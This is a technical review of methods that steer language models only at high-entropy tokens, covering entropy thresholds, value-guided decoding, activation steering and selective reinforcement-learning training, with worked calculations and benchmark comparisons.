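# Steering language models at high-entropy tokens: evidence, quality cost, detectability and reliability

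## What is a high-entropy token, and how can a model be influenced there?

A high-entropy token is one that a language model writes where several continuations are all fairly likely. Only a minority of tokens are like this. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability sits on "Paris", whereas a sentence that begins "The reason is" could go on in dozens of ways. Since 2024, researchers working on quite different ways of changing a model's behaviour have reported that the change happens mostly at high-entropy tokens. Several groups have built methods that intervene only there and leave the rest of the text to the unmodified model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*: intervening at every token takes a lot of computation, and it can lower quality by pulling the text too far from what the model would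 naturally write.

### From logits to entropy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when above 1 and sharpens them when below 1. The result is the next-token distribution. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

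Token entropy measures how widely the next-token distribution spreads its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. If only two tokens have any probability, 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.010 + 0.046, or about 0.056 nats. If they have 0.5 each, it is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. An even choice among ten tokens gives ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, not of the word that fills it. The same word can appear where the model's prediction is nearly certain in one line and where it is uncertain in the next.

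An entropy figure means little without its unit and temperature. *Taming the Thinker* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, so an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, which is 0.693 nats. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to roughly 0.91 and 0.09, which raises the entropy from 0.056 to 0.31 nats even though the logits stay the same.

Researchers also disagree on where "high" begins. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, set the threshold at 0.056 nats, which makes between 22% and 36% of tokens uncertain in the seven models they studied. Wang and colleagues use 0.672 nats, the value that one token in five exceeded in a large sample from Qwen3-8B. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, use 1.2. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a percentile instead of a fixed value.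 It selects, for example, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response, so it still selects tokens when training makes the model more confident and all its entropies fall. But a response's percentiles can be computed only once the response is complete. That works for training, but a rule that acts during generation needs its threshold in advance.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the probability of the most likely token, where a low value signals uncertainty. This takes less computation than entropy because it needs one number instead of a sum over the vocabulary. The two measures can disagree because the top token's probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided. For example, at one position two tokens might each have probability 0.5, while at another one token has 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each. The first position is more uncertain by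 top-token probability (0.5 against 0.6), but the second is much more uncertain by entropy (2.15 nats against 0.69).

In practice, the entropy rule may select every position that the probability rule selects, plus positions where one token is the favourite but many unlikely alternatives share the remaining probability. Fei and colleagues intervene when the top probability is below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family, and Hu and colleagues get their best results with an entropy threshold of about 1.0. If the top token's probability is 0.4 or less, the entropy is at least 1.05 nats (the minimum occurs with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), which is above Hu and colleagues' threshold.

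### Uncertain, consequential, or changed by training

Papers on this subject often conflate three properties of a token position: the next token is uncertain, the choice of token affects where the text ends up, and a trained model prefers a different token from the base model (the same model before that training).

At many uncertain positions, the choice of token doesn't matter. A model that begins a solution with "Okay, the shop sold 40 pens on Monday" could have begun with "Alright" and done the same arithmetic. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" among the most frequent low-probability tokens and describes them as largely interchangeable. (It calls them "decision-point tokens", but Akgül and colleagues use "decision points" for positions where the model has yet to commit to a line of reasoning.) *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company"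 and "company's", which split the probability and mean nearly the same thing.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token would change the outcome a great deal. In the paper's example, a model answering a question about the British head of state writes "The current year is 2021." Its answer will be Queen Elizabeth, but with "2024" it would have been King Charles. Wang and colleagues call every high-entropy token a forking token, which assumes that replacing any of them would change the outcome this much. That has to be shown, so the term is better kept for the narrower sense.

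Finding forking tokens in that sense requires experiments. Bigelow and colleagues let GPT-3.5 write a response, went back to each position, tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and compared the final answers. This used about a million tokens per response. Some forks were at unremarkable places. In one word problem, the most common final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) resampled two smaller models hundreds of times per position and found that, with that many samples, the distribution of answers changes smoothly except at a few sharp forks. Some of the jumps that appear with 30 samples are therefore probably noise.

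A token choice can matter to a model that samples from its own distribution only if the choice is somewhat uncertain. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If one token has 99% of the probability, writing it can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point. This casts doubt on part of the evidence in *Cliff Tokens*. Ko and colleagues ran 64 continuations from every position in mathematical solutions and marked a "cliff" wherever the estimated chance of a correct answer fell by more than a threshold, which was never below 18 percentage points. They classify 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B as near-certain tokens. Real drops of that size cannot occur at such positions, so most of these cliffs must be sampling error. Their finding about unlikely choices is more reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B,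 tokens other than the model's first choice at uncertain positions make up 4.8% of all tokens but 53% of the cliffs.

The reverse inference, that an uncertain token is likely to be consequential, is much weaker. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan a solution are among the 30% with the highest entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Labelling a token as planning is a judgement about its function and doesn't replace measuring its effect by resampling, but the gap between the two proportions is large. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) likewise distinguishes "pivotal" tokens, which shift the chance of success by at least 0.2, from tokens that are only improbable. In its worked example, GPT-4o wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had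 0.66, and the solution went from probable failure to probable success. Many less likely tokens in the same solution did not change the chance of success that much.

The one-point limit also applies only when the model generates text without intervention. Forcing in a token with a probability of 1% can change everything that follows, so overriding the model at a low-entropy position may still have a large effect.

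For the last of the three properties, take the sentence "Sure, I'd love to help you with that." In an example from Fei and colleagues, a chat-trained Llama-2 model supplies the opening words, while the base model, left alone, begins "Answer: 21 students didn't" and gets the sum wrong. Researchers locate such differences by running both models on the same text and comparing their distributions position by position, but their criteria vary. Akgül and colleagues count a position when the two models' first choices differ. Fei and colleagues count it when the trained model's first choice ranks below third for the base model. Others measure the distance between the whole distributions, usually starting from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

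$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as $P$ moves away from $Q$. If training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.5 each, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 1.61 nats, and that of the old from the new is 0.64 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and never exceeds ln 2. None of these criteria involves entropy, and training can overturn a choice the base model was confident about.

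### Four places to intervene

The logits are the most direct target. Guided decoding uses a second model during generation to change the next-token distribution or the chosen token. In Hu and colleagues' version, the second model is a value model, which predicts the finished response's reward from an unfinished response. Each candidate's probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. At temperature 1, this is equivalent to adding $\beta V$ to the logit. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point advantage in predicted reward raises one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 73%, but raises a token at 1% only to 2.7%. A larger $\beta$ raises the predicted reward but also increases the KL divergence from the base model.

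A method can also replace the chosen token without changing the probabilities. In *Nudging*, a large base model generates text until its top-token probability falls below a threshold. A much smaller chat-trained model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. That word affects the later text only as context for the base model.

Activation steering works further inside the network, on the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers each layer uses to represent a position. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic operation as $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The model's weights stay the same. One common choice for $v$, described in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), is the average difference between the activations that paired prompts produce. Entropy is available only after the last layer,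 so steering earlier layers at uncertain positions requires either computing the unsteered distribution first or relying on an estimate.

The remaining place to intervene is the training gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces a group of answers to a problem, an automatic check scores each as right or wrong, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, those two receive +1.73 and the other six receive −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it affected the reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept the gradient for only the 20% of tokens with the highest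 entropy. This selection happens only during training.

### The gate

The rule that decides where to act is the gate. For guided decoding with a value model, Hu and colleagues write it in this form:

$$\pi(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\,e^{\beta V(v)} & \text{if } H_t > \tau \\[2ex] \pi_{\text{base}}(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the entropy threshold, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the other kinds of intervention, the upper line becomes a replacement token, a steered activation or a gradient that training keeps. The intervention rate is the share of tokens at which the gate opens. A threshold below zero opens the gate at every token, giving dense intervention, and raising the threshold makes the intervention selective. Hu and colleagues also tested a gate that opens at random. Any claim that entropy helps choose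 where to intervene needs that control, since a few interventions might work just as well at any tokens.

The claim that an intervention applied at every token has most of its effect at a few tokens is easy to confuse with the claim that intervening only at those few loses little. A researcher can test the first claim by comparing two models' distributions along a finished text, but to test the second, they have to generate new text with the intervention limited to those tokens and score the results.

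Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a dense intervention has a 1% chance of changing each of 500 confident tokens. Its effect on each token is negligible, but more than 99% of responses will contain at least one such change, and any of these changes might alter the text that follows. A gate that blocks the intervention at confident positions prevents them all. Conversely, a dense intervention may change confident tokens throughout a response without any benefit. The gate then loses nothing, even though the intervention's effect was widespread.

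## Why does the same push change uncertain tokens more than confident ones?

A push on a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by the same factor whatever its probability. Doubling the odds takes a token from 50% to 67%, but a token at 1% only to 2%, and one at 99% only to 99.5%. Any model that ends in a softmax behaves this way, so effects would concentrate somewhat at high-entropy tokens even if the push were random. But large pushes can overturn a confident prediction, and guidance doesn't move uncertain tokens at all if they have equal value.

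### Where the exponential rule comes from

In guided decoding, the push on a token's logit is $\beta V$, which turns the base model's distribution $p$ into $p_\beta = p\,e^{\beta V}/Z$.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, obtained this rule as the solution to a trade-off. At each position they look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\beta \sum_v q(v)\,V(v) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

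The first term favours tokens with a high value, and the second penalises distance from the base model. $V(v)$ is the average reward of the responses the base model would produce after writing $v$. Substituting the rule turns the expression into $\ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the only maximum is at $q = p_\beta$.

If the values are exact, guiding every token already gives the best result for this trade-off at each position, so a gate can only do worse, though perhaps by very little. When selective guidance beats dense guidance, the cause must be something the derivation leaves out. Hu and colleagues suggest noise in the value model, which is plausible because a learned value model only estimates $V$.

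The derivation also treats each position separately. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that finding the optimum over whole responses is intractable, because it requires summing over every possible continuation of every candidate. The two optima can differ because the token-level rule treats two candidates as equal if their average rewards are equal. The whole-response optimum instead averages $e^{\beta r}$ over the continuations, where $r$ is the final reward, so it gives more weight to the candidate whose rewards vary more.

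### A push of one unit

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, the better one has a value 1 higher than the other, and $\beta = 1$. Guidance then adds 1 to the better token's log-odds. The table shows the result for three starting probabilities, with value gaps of 1 and 10.

| Better token's base probability | Entropy (nats) | Probability after a gap of 1 | KL divergence (nats) | Probability after a gap of 10 | KL divergence (nats) |
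|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.111 | >0.999 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.0097 | 0.996 | 4.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.996 | 0.0026 | >0.999 | 0.010 |

For very small pushes, the change in probability is $p(1-p)$ times the push, so the probability of the token at 0.50 changes about 25 times as much as that of either of the others.

The comparison assumes that the push is equally strong at uncertain and confident tokens. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a natural experiment for testing this. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but rounding differences give them slightly different logits. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks,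 because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks are active.

Yu and colleagues measured the difference in log-odds between the two programs, $\varepsilon$, for the tokens that a mixture-of-experts model had written. The differences were about as large at confident tokens as at uncertain ones. Their spread changed by less than a factor of two while $1-p$ varied over six orders of magnitude, and their rank correlation with it was only −0.028. Their effect on the probabilities was very unequal, because the ratio between the two programs' probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

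$$\frac{p}{q} = 1 + (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

A displacement of ln 2 separates 0.333 from 0.5, but it also separates 0.980 from 0.990.

These displacements weren't aimed at any goal, and a value model's pushes may vary in strength from place to place. But the result still matters when comparing a model before and after training. If training had shifted all the log-odds at random by similar amounts, the two models' distributions would still differ mostly at uncertain positions. Finding the differences there is therefore weak evidence that training targeted those positions.

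### From value to KL divergence

With more than two candidates, the variance of their values determines how far the distribution moves. Let $\mu(\beta)$ be the expected value under $p_\beta$.

1. Taking the logarithm of the rule and averaging over $p_\beta$ gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\beta\|p) = \beta\mu(\beta) - \ln Z(\beta)$.
2. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mu$, and the derivative of $\mu$ is the variance of $V$ under $p_\beta$.
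3. Differentiating the first line therefore gives $\mu + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(V) - \mu$, which leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(V)$.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives this proof. Integrating from zero yields

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\beta\,\|\,p) = \int_0^\beta t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(V)\,dt \;\approx\; \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_0(V)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the variance under the base distribution. The approximation holds for small $\beta$, as *Learning from samples* (2025) shows for distributions in general. Nothing in it is specific to rewards: *PowerFlow* (2026) uses the same identity with the length of a response in place of its value.

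In the two-token example, the variance is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap. With a gap of 1, the approximation gives 0.125 nats for the even split, against an exact value of 0.111. For the token at 0.01, it gives 0.005, about half the exact 0.0097. The first estimate is too high and the second too low because guidance changes the variance. Moving away from an even split reduces it, while raising a rare token's probability increases it.

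Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *BRAT* that the gain in expected reward from guidance is also an integral of the variance, which for small $\beta$ comes to about $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_0(V)$. Guiding a position where the values hardly vary therefore adds little reward and little KL divergence. The ratio of reward gain to KL divergence is about $2/\beta$ at every position where the values vary at all, so in this idealised setting, skipping the low-variance positions saves calls to the value model but doesn't increase the reward for a given divergence. The small divergences at confident tokens can still add up over a long response, which matters for output quality.

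### Entropy leaves room for differences in value

These formulas do not include entropy. If two synonyms each have a probability of 0.5 and the same value, the position has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the variance of value is zero, so rescaling cancels the push completely at any $\beta$.

Low entropy does limit the variance, provided the values stay within a range of width $R$. The most likely token has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, since otherwise every token's surprise, $-\ln p(v)$, would exceed $H$, and so would their average, which is the entropy. The other tokens therefore share at most $1-e^{-H}$, and each of them differs in value from the top token by at most $R$. This gives

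$$\mathrm{Var}_0(V) \;\le\; (1-e^{-H})\,R^2 \;\le\; H R^2$$

Under this bound, a confident position can't have a large variance unless $R$ is large, but an uncertain position can have any variance from zero upwards.

In practice the two often go together. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a strong association between high-entropy tokens and large jumps in predicted value from one token to the next. Jumps are a suitable measure because an exact value, like a chance of success, is the average over the possible next tokens, so the mean squared jump at a position equals the variance of value there. But the paper's jumps come from a learned value model, and an association across many tokens doesn't guarantee that any particular uncertain token matters.

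The condition on $R$ is the weakest part of the argument. With a value gap of 10, guidance raises a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.99 and moves the distribution by 4.56 nats, more than six times as far as it moves an even split. Raising a token from probability $p$ to certainty produces a KL divergence of $-\ln p$, so a complete reversal moves the distribution furthest where the model was most confident. In the two-token case, a distribution that gives one token a probability of 0.01 starts to move further than the even split at a gap of about 3.4, and the unlikely token becomes the more likely one at a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6.

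Gaps of that size are plausible. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of value models, average reward scores ranged from about −21 to 16, and they use $\beta = 1$ by default. An opening word that leads to a refusal and one that leads to a harmful answer could easily be 10 points apart. If the base model is confident in the harmful opening, an entropy gate blocks guidance where it would have had the largest effect. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have substantial effects later in the text.

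*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) studies a family of rules that includes the exponential one. Given the same scores, the other rules push unlikely tokens less. The rule with the weakest push changes a very unlikely token's log-probability by roughly the exponential rule's change multiplied by the token's own probability. In the two-token example, with a gap of 1 and a step size of 1, this rule raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.618, but raises 0.01 only to 0.0101. Even with a gap of 10, it raises 0.01 only to 0.011.

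Block and colleagues tested both extremes on coding and mathematics problems that a small Qwen3 model attempted repeatedly, with feedback after each attempt. A token's score was the change in its log-probability when they added the feedback to the prompt. The damped rule did better than the exponential rule in all eight combinations of benchmark and prompting method, possibly because scores for unlikely tokens are often wrong and protecting confident predictions limits the damage. But that protection would also block a correct score that favoured an unlikely token.

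### The gradient on a sampled token

Reinforcement learning pushes on the logits too, through the gradient. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, work out its size for GRPO, leaving aside the algorithm's clipping and assuming that the model has changed little since it wrote the answers. Suppose it wrote token $a$, and the answer received advantage $A$. Training then increases $A\ln\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the token's probability. By the definition of the softmax, $\ln\pi(a)$ equals the logit $z_a$ minus the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $\pi(v)$, so the push on each logit is

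$$\begin{cases} A\,(1-\pi(a)) & \text{for the token that the model wrote} \\ -A\,\pi(v) & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

*STARE* (2026) uses the same expression for the speed at which the logits change. When two out of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1.73. A sampled token with probability 0.5 then receives a push of 0.87 on its logit, while one with probability 0.99 receives 0.017. The softmax further shrinks the effect at the confident position, because the same change in logits moves the probabilities less there.

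The factor $1-\pi(a)$ depends on which token the model wrote, so it isn't a measure of entropy. If the model writes a token with a probability of 0.01 at a confident position, the push is 1.71, almost the full advantage. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the factor is $1-\sum_v \pi(v)^2$. This average is 0.02 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens, and 0.9 for an even choice among ten. At the confident position, half of the 0.02 comes from the 1% of cases where the model writes the unlikely token.

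At uncertain tokens where the choice doesn't affect the outcome, the gradient is large but mostly noise. Over many samples, the average push on a token's logit is $\pi(v)\,(\bar A_v - \bar A)$, where $\bar A_v$ is the average advantage of answers that use token $v$ at that position and $\bar A$ is the average over all answers. This has the same form as the initial effect of exponential reweighting on a token's probability, with advantage in place of value. For two interchangeable synonyms, the average push is zero, but each answer still pushes the synonym it contains up or down by half the advantage, depending on whether the rest of the answer was right. These pushes cancel only over many answers.

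These gradients are also taken with respect to the logits, while training changes weights that all positions share. An update from one position therefore changes the model's predictions at others, and hundreds of small pushes at confident tokens can add up if they point the same way.

### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

He and colleagues give another argument, which concerns information. They ask how the next-token distribution would change if one already knew whether the answer would turn out right. By Bayes' rule, knowing the outcome multiplies a token's probability by

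$$\frac{\text{chance of the outcome after this token}}{\text{chance of the outcome before it}}$$

They call the result the hindsight distribution. Its KL divergence from the original distribution, averaged over right and wrong outcomes, is the mutual information between the token and the outcome, given the text so far. Mutual information also equals the token's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the outcome is known:

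$$I(\text{token};\text{outcome}) = H(\text{token}) - H(\text{token}\mid\text{outcome}) \;\le\; H(\text{token})$$

The inequality holds because the remaining entropy can't be negative.

This is a ceiling, not an estimate. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two tokens, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. If one token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, knowing the outcome reduces the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the choice of token carries 0.368 nats of information about the outcome. If both tokens lead to a correct answer equally often, the choice carries no information about the outcome, even though the entropy is still 0.693 nats. The choice carries the full 0.693 nats only if the outcome reveals which token was chosen, for instance when one token always succeeds and the other always fails.

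The entropy bound is also less useful for comparing high-entropy tokens. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the outcome has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and no token can carry more information about the outcome than that. The maximum is therefore the same at a position with an entropy of 2.3 nats as at one with 0.7. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 nats is just below this limit, so the entropy bound can rule out large credit at many of the tokens they exclude but can hardly rank the ones they keep.

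The bound applies to an average, as He and colleagues note, so a single token can exceed it. Suppose a token with a probability of 0.01 always leads to a correct answer and the alternative never does. The entropy is 0.056 nats, but when the model writes the unlikely token, knowing that the answer was correct raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 1, a log-ratio of 4.6 nats. He and colleagues therefore treat uncertain positions as candidates for credit, and they ran separate training experiments to test whether updates there help.

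### An early rule that exempted confident positions

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) already protected confident predictions without using entropy. Its method aims to reduce repetition and drift in long generated texts. It compares a large language model with a small one from the same family, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M, because the small model should have the same faults in a stronger form. Each candidate's score is its log-probability under the large model minus its log-probability under the small one, and the method searches for text with a high total score.

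The contrastive score alone fails in two ways. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006 and a bad continuation can easily score higher. The score can also rank a nonsensical token first. "NetMessage" has a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model but $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one, which gives it a score of 10.6, the highest of all the candidates. Exponential reweighting with $\beta = 1$ would keep its probability below about 0.0001, because that rule retains the base probability as a factor. The contrastive score drops that factor, so it ranks candidates as exponential reweighting would with an extremely large $\beta$.

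Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility cutoff. A token stays in the running only if

$$p_{\text{large}}(v) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\max_w p_{\text{large}}(w), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

If the top token has a probability of 0.99, another token needs a probability of at least 0.099 to make the shortlist, but all the other tokens together have only 0.01. The top token is then the only candidate, so the score has no effect. This happens whenever the top probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Hu and colleagues also restrict guidance to a shortlist, but theirs contains a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so it can include very unlikely ones when the model is confident.

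The cutoff and an entropy gate can give conflicting results. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, Hu and colleagues' gate would open, even though the cutoff leaves only the top token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats and the gate stays closed, even though the cutoff leaves both.

When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the text's score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Removing the cutoff allows confident predictions to be overridden, but it also admits absurd candidates where the model is uncertain, such as "NetMessage" in a context where the correct token had a probability of only 0.1. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so it can't show how much of the drop came from overriding confident predictions.

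## Does reinforcement learning act mainly on uncertain tokens?

In mathematics, reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens can work as well as training on all of them, and in larger models it has worked better. Training on only the confident tokens usually works worse. But training on a random selection of tokens also comes close to training on all of them, so a good result from a few uncertain tokens doesn't prove that their uncertainty is the reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's predictions almost unchanged, and the ones it changes include some that the base model was confident about.

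### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues first measured how uncertain a reasoning model is at each token. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems a year, and recorded more than a million tokens. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the cutoff for the top fifth was 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "because" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions.

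They then trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes with DAPO, a version of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. At each size, one model learned from every token and another learned only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch of answers. Each table cell gives the result for all tokens first and for the top 20% second.

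| Base model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 → 54.2 | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 → 64.4 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 → 70.7 | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The advantage grows with the size of the model, but AIME is a small test. The largest gain, 11 points, is about three problems out of 30. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary DAPO three times, changing only the order of the training problems. The AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the differences at 8B are well within that. The 14B and 32B models improved on all six benchmarks, which is more convincing, although one lucky run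 could raise all six scores.

The selectively trained models also wrote longer answers, 60% longer at 14B, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. When Wang and colleagues continued training the 32B model with a higher limit on response length, its AIME 2024 score rose again, from 63.5% to 68.1%.

In the reverse test on the 8B model, training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave much worse results, despite using four times as many tokens, and the model's overall entropy dropped sharply. The exact share of uncertain tokens mattered less. Training on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy gave the 8B model similar results. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens.

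The reverse test may exaggerate the harm that confident tokens do in ordinary training. The gradient at a confident token is usually tiny, so it has little effect compared with the gradients at uncertain tokens. But Zhao and colleagues point out that Adam, the optimiser they use, cancels any constant scaling of the gradient. If training uses only tiny gradients, Adam enlarges them, and they can then move the weights as far as in ordinary training.

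Training also left the uncertain positions mostly where they were. Wang and colleagues took answers written by the trained 14B model and marked the 20% of positions where that model was most uncertain. They then marked the 20% where the base model was most uncertain on the same text, and 86.67% of the marked positions coincided. Only 20% would coincide by chance. The base model's entropy therefore predicts well where the trained model will be uncertain, but the overlap doesn't show where training changed the model's predictions.

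Zhao and colleagues repeated the selective training on Qwen3-8B-Base, with mixed results:

| Tokens used in training | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, with Wang and colleagues' released script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of each batch, with the DAPO run's settings | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response, with the DAPO run's settings | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

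The released script beat DAPO by about 6 points on both AIME sets and tied with it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But with the DAPO run's settings, training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch did worse on every benchmark than training on all tokens. Selecting the top 20% within each response instead restored the advantage on AIME.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how a batch-wide cutoff treats whole responses. It keeps most tokens of a long, uncertain, wrong answer but can remove every token of a confident, correct one. Each row in the table is a single run, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but selecting uncertain tokens clearly fails to help under some training settings.

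### Random tokens as a control

Neighbouring tokens in an answer share a reward and much of their context, so their gradients overlap heavily. A model might therefore learn well from any reasonable subset of them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, tested this by training on a random half of the tokens. They doubled the gradient at each selected token, which keeps the expected total gradient the same as with all tokens.

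Over five runs with Qwen3-8B, both methods averaged 76.8% accuracy on MATH500, and the differences on AIME were within the margin of error. The choice of tokens can still matter. Training on only the first half of every response reduced MATH500 accuracy to 63.3%, presumably because the model never learned from the ends of its answers.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared random and high-entropy tokens directly, again with Qwen3-8B-Base. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 34.4% when training used all tokens, 33.7% with a random 20%, and 34.4% with only high-entropy tokens. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

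The averages hide differences between the benchmarks. High-entropy tokens gave the best result of the three on MATH, 74.4%, but the worst on AIME, where accuracy was 1.8%, against 5.8% with all tokens and 8.1% with random ones. This is the opposite of Wang and colleagues' pattern, in which AIME gained most, though scores this low depend on very few solved problems. (Most of the paper is about attention entropy, which measures how widely a token draws on the earlier text. It is only weakly correlated with token entropy, at −0.19, so those results don't bear on uncertain tokens.)

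Zhao and colleagues weight each token by its entropy rank within the response, giving the most uncertain tokens the most weight. The weight halves with every 10% step down the ranking in correct answers and every 14% in wrong ones. As a random control, they shuffled the ranks. They also tested reversing them, so that the most confident tokens received the most weight.

| Token weights | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
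|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for uncertain tokens | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Shuffled | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Highest for confident tokens | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Equal | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

The first three rows suggest that the order matters a lot, but the last row makes them harder to interpret. Shuffling the weights barely changes the expected gradient except in scale, so shuffled weights should perform about as well as equal weights. Yet the two differ by almost 14 points on MATH500. Much of that gap is probably chance, since the three ordinary DAPO runs had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on the same benchmark. The other gaps could be partly chance too.

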